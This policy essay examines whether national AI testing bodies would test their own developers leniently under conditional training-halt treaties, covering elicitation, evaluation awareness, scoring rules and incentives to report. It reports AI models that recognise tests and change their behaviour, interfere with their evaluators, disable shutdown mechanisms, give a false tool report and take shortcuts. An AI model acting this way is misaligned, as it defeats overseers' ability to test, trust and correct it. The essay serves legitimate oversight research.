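# Lenient testing of a country's own AI developers under international training-halt agreements

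## Halt agreements and the national bodies that would do the testing

A conditional halt is an agreement to stop specified AI training only if an official body finds that a stated condition holds. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting it. Here, the agreement covers the training of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, and the condition might be that a model has come close to escaping human control. Researchers have proposed treaties of this kind, and at least one proposal would have government institutes in the member countries do the testing.

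When a national institute tests its own country's developers, a finding, meaning an official conclusion that a model meets the condition for a halt, could stop work that its government regards as vital to the economy and national security. The institute therefore has a reason to test leniently, and other countries have a reason to suspect that it does. No halt treaty exists yet, so arguments about this problem draw on models of how states behave and on precedents from other fields.

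The main alternative to a conditional halt is a fixed compute cap, which forbids any training run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, whatever the resulting model is like. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals of both kinds. One draft treaty, by Tolga Bilge, would prohibit all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the figure at which EU law begins to treat a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. A cap has the advantage that its inspectors deal with physical things, since large training runs need many specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Its disadvantage is that compute is only a rough guide to danger. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, so the cap has to be lowered repeatedly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler,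 whose work the review discusses, would revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. A cap also stops harmless models along with dangerous ones. A conditional halt lets developers continue until there is evidence of danger, but it depends entirely on whoever gathers and judges that evidence.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, ended their review by proposing their own agreement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would need both the United States and China as members, and would ideally cover private and state developers, both civilian and military.

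The treaty begins with a compute threshold, a number of operations above which a developer must submit to testing. Crossing the threshold does not by itself stop the developer's work. The proposal leaves the figure to the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up since 2023 to study and test advanced models. The institutes would also decide how to count the operations and when to revise the threshold. Other proposals for international agreements set thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

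Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would audit models during training, at intervals that the institutes approve. The auditors would need grey-box or white-box access. A black-box tester can only type something in and read what comes out, as an ordinary user does. Full white-box access lets the tester read the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), watch the internal activity they produce, and train the model further to see what else it will do. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and internal safety procedures.

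The institutes then judge the model's risk. They "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. They may also ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level. The word "convinced" puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the pause follows only if the institutes "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk", which puts the burden on the testers. The proposal does not settle what happens if the institutes cannot tell whether a model's risk is acceptable.

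Such cases could be common. The UK institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, another researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect. But a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, he says, because answering questions about biology falls well short of helping a novice make a weapon. A tester who gets an alarming score still has to decide what it means, and two honest testers could disagree.

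If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, each member state must make sure that development pauses on its own territory. To check on one another, states could track shipments of AI chips, require cloud companies to report how much compute their customers use, use remote sensing to look for data centres, and inspect sites. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out the inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. These measures would help to catch a country that kept training after a finding, but would do little to reveal that an institute had avoided making one.

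### Whose training stops

Scholefield and colleagues propose that states pause development of the model in question, which, read literally, covers one model. But their summary describes an international network of institutes with "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable", which could cover much more. They do not say whether one institute's finding is enough, or whether a rival developer in another country with a similar model must also stop.

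Under a collective trigger, one country's finding halts covered training in every member country. If the American institute finds that a model being trained in California hides its abilities from testers, covered training stops in California, Shanghai, London and everywhere else in the treaty's membership. Under an own-firm trigger, a country's finding halts only the developer concerned, or only that country's developers. If a Chinese body reaches the same conclusion about a model in Shanghai, the Shanghai firm or perhaps all Chinese firms stop, while Californian firms continue.

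Both rules have advantages. Frontier developers use broadly similar methods, so a dangerous property in one firm's model is some evidence about its competitors' next models, and halting only the firm whose model failed could leave most of the danger in place. But a collective trigger requires a government to shut down part of its own industry because of a finding by a foreign institute whose evidence it may be unable to check. An own-firm trigger requires less of the other members, but the direct burden of a finding falls on the country that makes it.

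### What the testers would look for

Under a treaty about loss of control, much of the testers' work would be looking for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One sign is deception, such as giving a false account of what it has done or behaving well only when it detects a test. Another is power-seeking, such as gathering money, passwords, computing resources or copies of itself beyond what its task requires. A third is resisting oversight by switching off monitoring, evading shutdown or tampering with its own evaluation. Developers have already seen some of this behaviour. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, as Lim and Kok report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). According to Wagman (2026), in *The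 U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, the agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them. Such signs are hard to measure reliably because a model that detects tests may also conceal the other signs, and a change in the wording of a prompt can shift results considerably. The findings therefore depend partly on how thoroughly the tester looks.

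### Why the testing falls to the home body

Tests of this depth need access that companies and governments rarely give to foreigners. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model and strip out its safeguards. Some tests also draw on secret knowledge, for instance about nuclear weapons, and need staff with security clearances. Marta Ziosi and colleagues point out that an institute may be able to run such evaluations only on models from its own jurisdiction. Scholefield and colleagues cite this work and expect that institutes would therefore have to recognise one another's results under an international agreement. The national testing body of the developer's own country (the "home body") would usually run the tests, and the other members would largely have to rely on its findings.

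The obstacle is particularly high between the United States and China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the talks between the two governments, reports that Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, and that in Washington this can easily sound like a bid for sensitive American technology. In 2026 the US government used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, because it feared that adversaries would get round the model's safeguards. A government that worries about foreigners querying a model is very unlikely to give the weights to a rival's testers. Allies have cooperated more closely. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1,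 before release.

### Who tests today

In the United States, the main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that advises but does not regulate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have voluntary agreements that let CAISI evaluate advanced models, but it has no power to hold a model back. Other agencies test for particular dangers. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could aid nuclear or radiological proliferation.

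A June 2026 executive order added a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattack. National-security agencies lead the process in coordination with CAISI. The order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, whereas the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require testing earlier, during development. The benchmark is secret, and Asia Society notes reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. As a result, a foreign government would have had less information for judging the quality of American testing.

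The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and has worked with developers and research groups on outline safety cases, beginning with one about offensive cyber capabilities. The European Union's counterpart is the AI Office. Unlike CAISI, it works from a binding statute, the AI Act, which gives it the task of revising the threshold of 10²⁵ operations above which a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk.

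The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content and data, runs a registration system for generative AI services and requires security assessments from developers of large language models. In this respect China's controls are stricter than those of the United States. But Asia Society, an American think tank, judges that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners most often take for a counterpart to CAISI, is a network of existing institutions. It does not test models itself, but several of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chinese testers also seem to work less closely with developers than CAISI does in the United States. The Chinese system is changing quickly, however. A national standards committee's safety framework of September 2025 already covers loss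 of control and grades risks by severity, so a future evaluator would have an official list of dangers to start from.

The American system has a similar problem. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test models are not the people who can give orders. If a halt treaty took effect now, neither country would have a single body with both the skill to make a finding and the power to enforce it.

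### The position in late 2026

No government has signed a halt treaty, and talks between the United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models, have covered more modest measures. The two governments held a first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the US administration changed. Presidents Trump and Xi took up the idea again in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two presidents then met in Washington. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred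 term, where the Chinese text uses "AI" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

An incident channel is much weaker than a halt agreement. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, so the system would rely on each country to report on itself. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements have not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism does not need prior trust, only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities. Earlier hotlines have a less encouraging record. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

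Testing practice is the agenda item closest to a halt agreement. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would share methods without committing to act on the results. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*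 (2026) reported that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global regulation of AI. The two leaders are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Proposals for firmer commitments have come from outside government. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", with action inside companies, among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, including China. His plan includes placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, replied that this helps within a laboratory but leaves open how Washington and Beijing could each know what the other's laboratories are doing.

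Wagman would have the two governments agree in advance on a set of warning signs and on which development steps would slow or pause in response. The signs might include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate evaluations, sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, those steps would slow or pause before any model had that capability. This conditional halt would be triggered at an earlier stage than the one in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice. How detectable cheating would be depends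 on the sign. A rival government might notice a jump in computing power from outside, through chip purchases or electricity use. Only the people running an evaluation would see a model's attempts to manipulate it, and most of them would work for the developer or for their country's testing body.

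## What counts as shielding a developer

Shielding means testing or judging a domestic developer more leniently than the evidence warrants, in order to avoid a finding. Both the leniency and the purpose are required. A national testing body that runs a weak test because its staff don't know how to run a better one is not shielding the developer. A body is also not shielding if its director badly wants a clean result but its staff test thoroughly and report what they find.

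The most practical way to judge leniency is to compare how a testing body treats domestic and foreign models. If it would have made more attempts, demanded more access or read the same transcript as a warning had the developer been foreign, it is being lenient with its own country's developer. A body that is lax with every developer would pass this check, so it also helps to ask what the body would have done if a finding had carried no consequences. Purpose is harder to prove because officials rarely write it down, and the person who intends to shield the developer may not be the one running the test. A minister who cuts the testing period from six weeks to one, expecting a shorter test to find less, shields the developer even if every tester works honestly.

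### Forms of shielding, in the order of a test

A testing body that wants to avoid a finding against a developer can decline to test, test late, make little effort to draw out what the model can do, warn the developer beforehand, interpret ambiguous results in the developer's favour, or withhold a result.

A testing body can shield a developer by not testing its model. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the institutes could do this by undercounting a training run's operations so that it falls just below the threshold for testing. A body can also test a model but skip the areas where it expects to find problems. Every test has gaps, so a gap alone does not show shielding. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined four models for signs that they would sabotage safety research, and stated in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*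 that they had tested no other route to harm.

Even a thorough test may be useless if it comes after training has ended, because its findings can no longer halt the run. By then the developer may also be using the model in its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes alignment tests that now come before staff can widely use such models as coding agents. The company evidently thinks the risk starts well before release.

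Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into drawing out what a model can or will do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that without it a tester can miss abilities that the model has but does not show under default settings. Weak elicitation takes little effort and leaves little evidence. The tester makes few attempts, uses one generic prompt, or leaves the model's safeguards on so that it refuses the dangerous tasks. In tests for misalignment, the tester also has to find the situation that provokes the bad behaviour, and one who hopes for a clean result can stop looking early. Anthropic's alignment researchers concede that different rates of misbehaviour across models might partly reflect their own failure to find the right set-up for each one.

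A developer that knows the contents of a danger test in advance can train its model to refuse or fail those tasks, or to behave well in those scenarios. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI amended it to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. That timing matters for judging whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. Testers have to give the developer some warning because it must provide access to the model. Sharing the test date is normal, but revealing the scenarios can spoil the test.

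After testing, a testing body can interpret the results generously, which is easiest when they are unclear, or it can reach an alarming conclusion and keep it inside the government. Secrecy can be justified, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers. But foreign governments would be unable to tell whether a conclusion was withheld for security or to shield the developer.

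### Four things that look similar from outside

Each form of shielding can produce a miss, where testing clears a model that meets the halt condition. Misses can also have several other causes.

A developer might hide its own alarming test results or give the testers a weakened version of the model. The network's guidance notes that testers sometimes receive a degraded model by accident, through compression or a faulty configuration, and that overall scores may not reveal it. A developer could do the same on purpose. The home body is then deceived, but it begins to shield the developer if it suspects the deception and chooses not to check.

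Lack of skill can also make tests lenient, and it affects even the best-informed testers. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported on a test of whether the model could take harmful actions rarely enough to escape detection before release. The company concluded that its failure to draw out the model's full ability was serious enough to undermine its confidence in the result, and it had no replacement test ready. A national body with less access and less money will often be in the same position. Its mistakes should also appear in its tests of foreign models, whereas shielding should favour the home developer.

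In an honest disagreement, testers draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In 2025 institutes from several countries graded the behaviour of the same AI agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where one annotator saw harm and another did not. These cases raised questions such as whether it is always unsafe for an agent to unblock a website, and whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Testers can still disagree on such questions after sharing all their evidence.

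Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, may lead to shielding. Capture is a relationship that develops over years, while shielding is what a body did in a particular test, so either can occur without the other. A government could order an independent-minded institute to protect a national champion, and a captured institute might test a harmless model and correctly clear it.

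### How much room a tester has

The 2025 exercise gives some idea of how much ordinary technical choices can change a result. It was the third joint exercise by the international network of government testing bodies, which published the results in January 2026. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led on cyberattacks. The participants kept the models anonymous and deliberately varied the settings to learn how to test better, so the differences in results are not evidence that any participant was biased.

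For the cyber tests, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 that proved much easier. The testers gave each model ten attempts per task and then changed one setting at a time.

With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded on 0.675 of its Intercode attempts. When the testers added instructions to reason through the problem, its score fell to 0.620. Model F's score fell from 0.565 to 0.508 when its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and included an example. If a treaty had set its threshold at 0.65, Model E would have crossed it with the standard prompt but not with the added instructions. A tester might well make these additions to help the models, but both models scored lower with them.

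These differences may be largely noise. Seah and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the variations together and found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a single tool. But even if the choice of prompt makes no real difference, a body that runs a test several ways can exploit the noise by reporting only the lowest score.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a clearer effect. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average Intercode score by about 39%. UK AISI's summary of the work, *International joint testing exercise*, attributes this sensitivity to Model F, but the full report and its data show it in Model E. In a dispute over a halt, a rival government could easily mistake an error like this for manipulation.

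The agents' success fell only slightly when they lost a tool. Without direct access to the programming language Python, they ran it through the command line, and without the command line, they ran commands through Python. But these workarounds used many more tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. On Intercode, removing the Python tool raised Model F's token use by a factor of about 120. Under a tight token limit, it would probably have failed many more tasks without the tool.

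The token limit mattered mainly when it was low. Doubling it from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, but at 150,000 tokens, success on Cybench barely reached 5%, compared with roughly 8% and 10% for the two models at the full limit. UK AISI cautions that stronger models may need more tokens on harder tasks, so a limit that was high enough last year could cause testers to miss a dangerous ability this year.

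Plain mistakes also lowered the scores. The instructions for one Intercode task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. An outsider who saw only the final score could not tell whether a test had been set up poorly by accident or on purpose.

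Testers also have discretion in how they grade results. In the tests on fraud and leaks, two AI models graded the agents' behaviour alongside human annotators. The AI graders disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and in most languages they were more lenient, partly because they missed inconsistencies. A body that used such graders to save money would tend to report models as safer than human graders would, even without intending to.

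### One model, three scores

The tester also has to decide how to count repeated attempts. On Intercode, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks (49%) on some attempts but failed them on others, and Model F did the same on 45 (57%). Whether a model can do such a task depends on how many tries it gets and what the tester counts as success.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of breaking out of a sealed test environment on each independent attempt. Its score on a single try is 30%. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so its chance of at least one success in ten is about 97%. If the tester requires success on most of the ten attempts, the model's chance of being counted as capable is about 5%. With a treaty threshold of 50%, the same model is over the threshold by the second measure and under it by the other two.

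All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 97% figure is relevant if a model could keep trying to escape until it succeeded, and the 30% figure is relevant if the first failure would alert the guards and end the attempt. Under the network's guidance, testers should choose the method that fits what they want to measure and document the choice. This helps only if they choose before seeing the scores. A body that calculates all three figures and only then chooses the lowest is shielding the developer, even if its published reasoning is sound.

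The gap between the measures depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. A model that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven also averages 30%, but extra attempts do not help it. The large share of Intercode tasks with mixed results suggests that the counting rule would often matter.

### Why misalignment leaves more room still

Unlike a hacking puzzle, a test for misalignment has no right answer. It is meant to show how a model would behave when the stakes are real, but the model may be able to tell that the stakes in the test are not. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

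Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which were which. A model's score can be read as the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Some questions that worked well on one model did little better than chance on another, and using a fixed set of questions understated models' awareness of being tested by up to eight points. A tester who asks the wrong questions can therefore underestimate this awareness, just as they can underestimate a model's hacking ability.

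Making tests more realistic only partly prevents models from recognising them. Souly and colleagues closely simulated a commercial coding tool, and models could barely distinguish the simulation from real use on everyday coding tasks. When the researchers used it to offer opportunities for sabotage, all the models they checked still found it more test-like than real work. The task itself can reveal that it is a test, because few models have yet had a real chance to sabotage a laboratory's safety research.

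Even the measured amount of suspicion that a model voices depends on the counting rule. In the British tests, another AI model ran the conversation and could go back and try a different approach if the tested model said it suspected a test, so one test could have several branches. A model that voiced suspicion in the first branch but not in the last would count as suspicious under an "any branch" rule but not under a "last branch" rule. Souly and colleagues kept these measures separate. A body that published only the last-branch figure would make its tests look more reliable than they were.

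A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects a grade, or badly because it expects no real consequences. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on investigating bad behaviour by AI models, mentions work by Lindner and colleagues in which Google's Gemini models recognised a test for a particular bad action and then took that action on purpose. A tester can therefore cite the model's awareness as a reason to discount either a reassuring result or an alarming one, and a body that wanted to protect its developer would discount only the alarming ones.

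Experts already read such results differently. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and saw low rates of misbehaviour. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that these rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model so often recognised the tests. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, but acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its tests can show. OpenAI also had other evidence, including a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both positions are defensible. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty does not settle what happens when testers cannot tell whether a model is safe, so Apollo's reading could either stop the training or let it continue.

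#### Confusion or intent

A tester might catch a model doing something alarming, such as deleting the code that monitors it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* calls this misalignment if the model knowingly violated the user's intent, and a mistake if it caused harm without realising. The essay lists ten alarming cases for which later investigation found a more innocent explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped doing this once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

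Examining a model's internal activity does not always settle whether it was being deceptive. Anthropic investigated a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a software tool that returned the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492 instead of 491, and then told the user that the tool had returned 491. The first analysis found internal activity associated with deception. A closer one suggested that the model had already worked out the right answer while reading the question and had repeated it. But immediately after giving the false report, the model showed signs of recognising it as misleading. A lenient tester could stop at the innocent explanation of how the error arose and leave out the later signs of recognition, which a strict tester could emphasise.

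A careful investigation may also end without an answer. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on telling malign intent from confusion, examined why Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, took shortcuts. The researchers established that the model tended to avoid effort. They found no good evidence that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes, but they could not confidently rule this out. If the halt condition requires intent, a home body could honestly report such a case as unproven, and a rival government could sincerely believe the report was a whitewash.

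### Three hard cases

The first case is a home body that tests a model, sees that the model recognises the tests, and issues no verdict. Private testers have done this. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic chose not to report full results from one set of tests because the model had shown clear signs of recognising them. Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 formally for a similar reason and said its testing should count neither for nor against the model. A home body that did the same and explained why would not be shielding the developer. But if the treaty lets training continue until there is a finding, no verdict has the same practical effect as a clean one. The body would be shielding the developer if it dropped the matter to avoid a finding when it could develop better tests, or if it had readily condemned foreign models that recognised its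 tests just as often.

In the second case, a test score is above the danger line, but the body relies on people's opinions instead. The essay *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated* describes something close to this at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with one experimental set-up on a task whose threshold was 100-fold, yet the company based its judgement about the model's autonomy mainly on an internal survey of 16 people. A national body might have good reason to accept such a survey, because the staff know the model well and one very high score can be weak evidence about research in general. But the staff also work for the company that a halt would hurt. Relying on the survey is a questionable but honest judgement if the body had planned from the start to give it more weight than the score. If the body sought a survey after seeing the score, it was probably reading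 an ambiguous result favourably to avoid a finding.

The last case is a body that keeps investigating an alarming result until it finds a reason to dismiss it. For example, an agent disables its monitoring, the testers rerun the scenario with clearer instructions, the agent behaves, and the body records the first result as a mistake and clears the model. Following up is good practice, because alarms can be false. When Souly and colleagues had people review a sample of the transcripts that an AI grader had flagged for sabotage, every flag in the sample was a false alarm. But reviewing only flagged transcripts can lower the count of bad acts and never raise it. A body that spends weeks on every alarm but accepts every clean result with little scrutiny is being lenient, and if it does so only for domestic models, shielding is the most likely explanation. If the halt condition is that a model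 disables its monitoring for any reason, confusion is no defence, and a body that clears the model on that ground has avoided a finding it should have made.

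## Why a national body might go easy on its own developers

The argument that a national testing body will shield its own country's developers has four premises. The body answers to a government, and that government would lose from a halt. Evidence about a model's danger is usually ambiguous, so the body can often give a clean result without saying anything false. Outsiders can rarely prove leniency, so the government risks little by encouraging it. If all of this is true, a clean result from a developer's own national body is weak evidence that a model is safe. But every premise has exceptions, and in some cases they reverse the conclusion.

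### Where the argument could fail

A testing body that answers to a government may not do everything that government wants. Its staff have professional reputations, and a scientist ordered to hide a result can resign and tell a journalist why, so open orders are risky. Quieter methods, such as shortening the test or appointing a director who dislikes alarming conclusions, give the staff less to object to.

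A dangerous model also threatens its home country first, which is the best reason to doubt that a government would shield one. The developer's staff usually start using the model before customers do, often on systems in the same country. A government that hid the danger would risk harm to its own citizens and companies, and perhaps its hold on power. On this view, even a selfish government should want strict tests, at least for loss of control, because nobody at home gains if a model escapes.

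However, the losses from a halt are certain and immediate, while the harm it would prevent is uncertain and may come after the current officials have left. Governments have been slow to report disease outbreaks, even though these also hurt the country where they start. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, recount how health authorities in Guangdong told China's national ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in November 2002. China did not report the outbreak, which turned out to be SARS, to the World Health Organization until February 2003. An earlier draft under the same title, Malani (2006), allows for two reasons why a government might give too little weight to an epidemic: the harm comes later, and the government may not care enough about its people's welfare.

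If a model copied itself to outside servers and resisted attempts to delete it, few testers could call that harmless. But a conditional halt is meant to take effect before things go that far, so testing bodies would mostly have to decide based on earlier and weaker signs.

A national body's leniency can also be exposed. Once a developer releases a model, thousands of outside researchers can probe it, and a body that cleared it too easily may look incompetent or dishonest. The risk of exposure deters leniency less if the developer uses the model only internally, or if the first clear proof that the body missed a danger is a disaster. Malani describes the same difficulty with disease outbreaks. WHO can confirm that a country concealed an outbreak only after it has grown into an epidemic, and by then the country has lost so much that further punishment adds little.

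### When a state would report a danger

A simple inequality combines the costs and benefits. Suppose that a testing body has finished its tests, and that the body and its government act as one. The state reports the danger when

p · s · L > H + R

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the country's loss if it is, and s is the share of the risk that a halt would remove. H is the country's loss from halting, and R is its loss from falling behind rivals that keep training. By reporting, the state expects to avoid p · s · L in harm and to lose H + R. It therefore reports only if p is above (H + R) / (s · L).

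The numbers below are illustrative and in arbitrary units, because nobody has measured these quantities for AI. Let L be 1000 and H be 30. Under an own-firm trigger, foreign developers continue, so the country loses ground to them (R = 40). Those developers may also build an equally dangerous model, so the halt removes only 40% of the risk (s = 0.4). The state reports if p, its estimate of the probability that the danger is real, is above (30 + 40)/(0.4 × 1000), or 0.175. At an estimate of 10%, it would stay silent.

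Under a collective trigger, rivals stop too, so R falls to zero and s rises to perhaps 0.9. It stays below 1 because countries outside the agreement and secret training still pose some risk. The threshold falls to 30/900, or about 0.033. A leading state has a more valuable industry to interrupt, so its H might be 80 and its threshold about 0.089.

| Trigger | State | s | H | R | Reports if p is above |
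|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-firm | Typical | 0.4 | 30 | 40 | 0.175 |
| Own-firm | Leading | 0.4 | 80 | 40 | 0.300 |
| Collective | Typical | 0.9 | 30 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Collective | Leading | 0.9 | 80 | 0 | 0.089 |

In this model, a collective trigger can make shielding less tempting despite its harsher consequences, because the halt removes more of the danger and the reporting state does not fall behind. With these numbers, the two effects are about equally important. Removing R alone would lower the typical state's threshold from 0.175 to 0.075, and raising s alone would lower it to 0.078.

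Using the same H for both triggers may be unfair, because an own-firm halt might stop one developer while a collective halt stops all of them. But H would have to rise from 30 to about 158 before the typical state had as much reason to stay silent under a collective trigger as under an own-firm trigger. A more serious weakness is that the collective trigger's advantage depends on rivals really stopping. If the leading state expects them to continue in secret, s and R return to their own-firm values, and that state's threshold is 0.3 under either trigger.

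The inequality also gives some idea of how much the threat to the home country matters. If most of the danger comes from one model, and foreign developers are far from building anything like it, an own-firm halt might remove 80% of the risk instead of 40%. The typical state's threshold would then be about 0.088, half its earlier value. A government that gave future harm only half weight would need twice as much evidence, which would bring the threshold back to 0.175. So whether self-interest makes a government strict depends largely on how close foreign developers are to building a similar model and how much weight its officials give to future harm.

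### Pressure, waiting and false alarms

The inequality leaves out the pressure on whoever stops training worldwide. After a finding under a collective trigger, governments, developers and investors in every other member country would want to know whether the finding was right. If it was a false alarm, the testing body and its government would take the blame. Call this extra penalty B. With B at 20, the typical state's threshold rises from 0.033 to 0.056, still well below the own-firm figure.

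But B also gives a state a reason to wait for another body to report first. Suppose some other country will trigger the halt anyway with probability w. If it does, the first state gets the same protection and bears the same H, but avoids B. Reporting is then worthwhile only if p is above [H + B/(1 − w)] / (s · L). With an 80% chance that another body will act, the typical state's threshold is 0.144, and with a 90% chance it is 0.256, which is higher than under the own-firm trigger. If several bodies reason this way, each may wait for the others while the training continues. When B is zero, w does not affect the threshold, because the state bears H whoever triggers the halt. An agreement could therefore reduce free-riding by shielding the reporting country from blame, for example by allowing confidential or joint reports.

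A national body would be tempted to wait only if another country's body was likely to find the same danger. Foreign testers would rarely have access to the model, so they would have to find the danger in a similar model from their own country. This is plausible when developers in several countries have similarly capable models, but much less so when one country is well ahead.

A trailing state may instead be tempted to raise a false alarm. It could declare one of its own models dangerous and, under a collective trigger, stop the leader's developers along with its own. Suppose the trailing state loses 20 from halting, because its industry is smaller, and gains 30 from holding back the leader. It then benefits overall from a halt even if p is zero. A pause alone does not close the gap, so the gain would have to come from using the time to build up chip production or catch up on methods, or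 from preventing a lead that was about to become permanent. A false alarm would also damage the state's own developers and its credibility. Under an own-firm trigger this motive disappears, because the alarm would stop only the state's own developers.

The outbreak literature has no close equivalent, since a country that reports a disease bears the sanctions itself and gains nothing from its neighbours' losses. In a footnote, Malani considers a country that reports an outbreak after a negative test. It might do so to get medical aid if it thought the test had missed something, but not if its surveillance was good enough. That report would be a precaution, whereas a trailing state might raise an alarm it did not believe. The leader would know this and might dismiss its rival's sincere warning as a trick.

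The leading country's developers will usually be the first to build a model that meets the halt condition, so in most cases that country's testing body will face the decision first. At present that country is the United States. Its testing body would have to interrupt the most valuable industry and would have little reason to expect a foreign body to act in its place. The leading state's threshold under a collective trigger, 0.089 without B and 0.111 with it, is therefore more relevant than the typical state's. It is still much lower than the leading state's threshold of 0.3 under an own-firm trigger.

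### Why a body might avoid looking

The discussion so far has covered tests that are already complete. But a state that would not report a danger has little reason to look for one. Economists have studied this problem in banking and public health.

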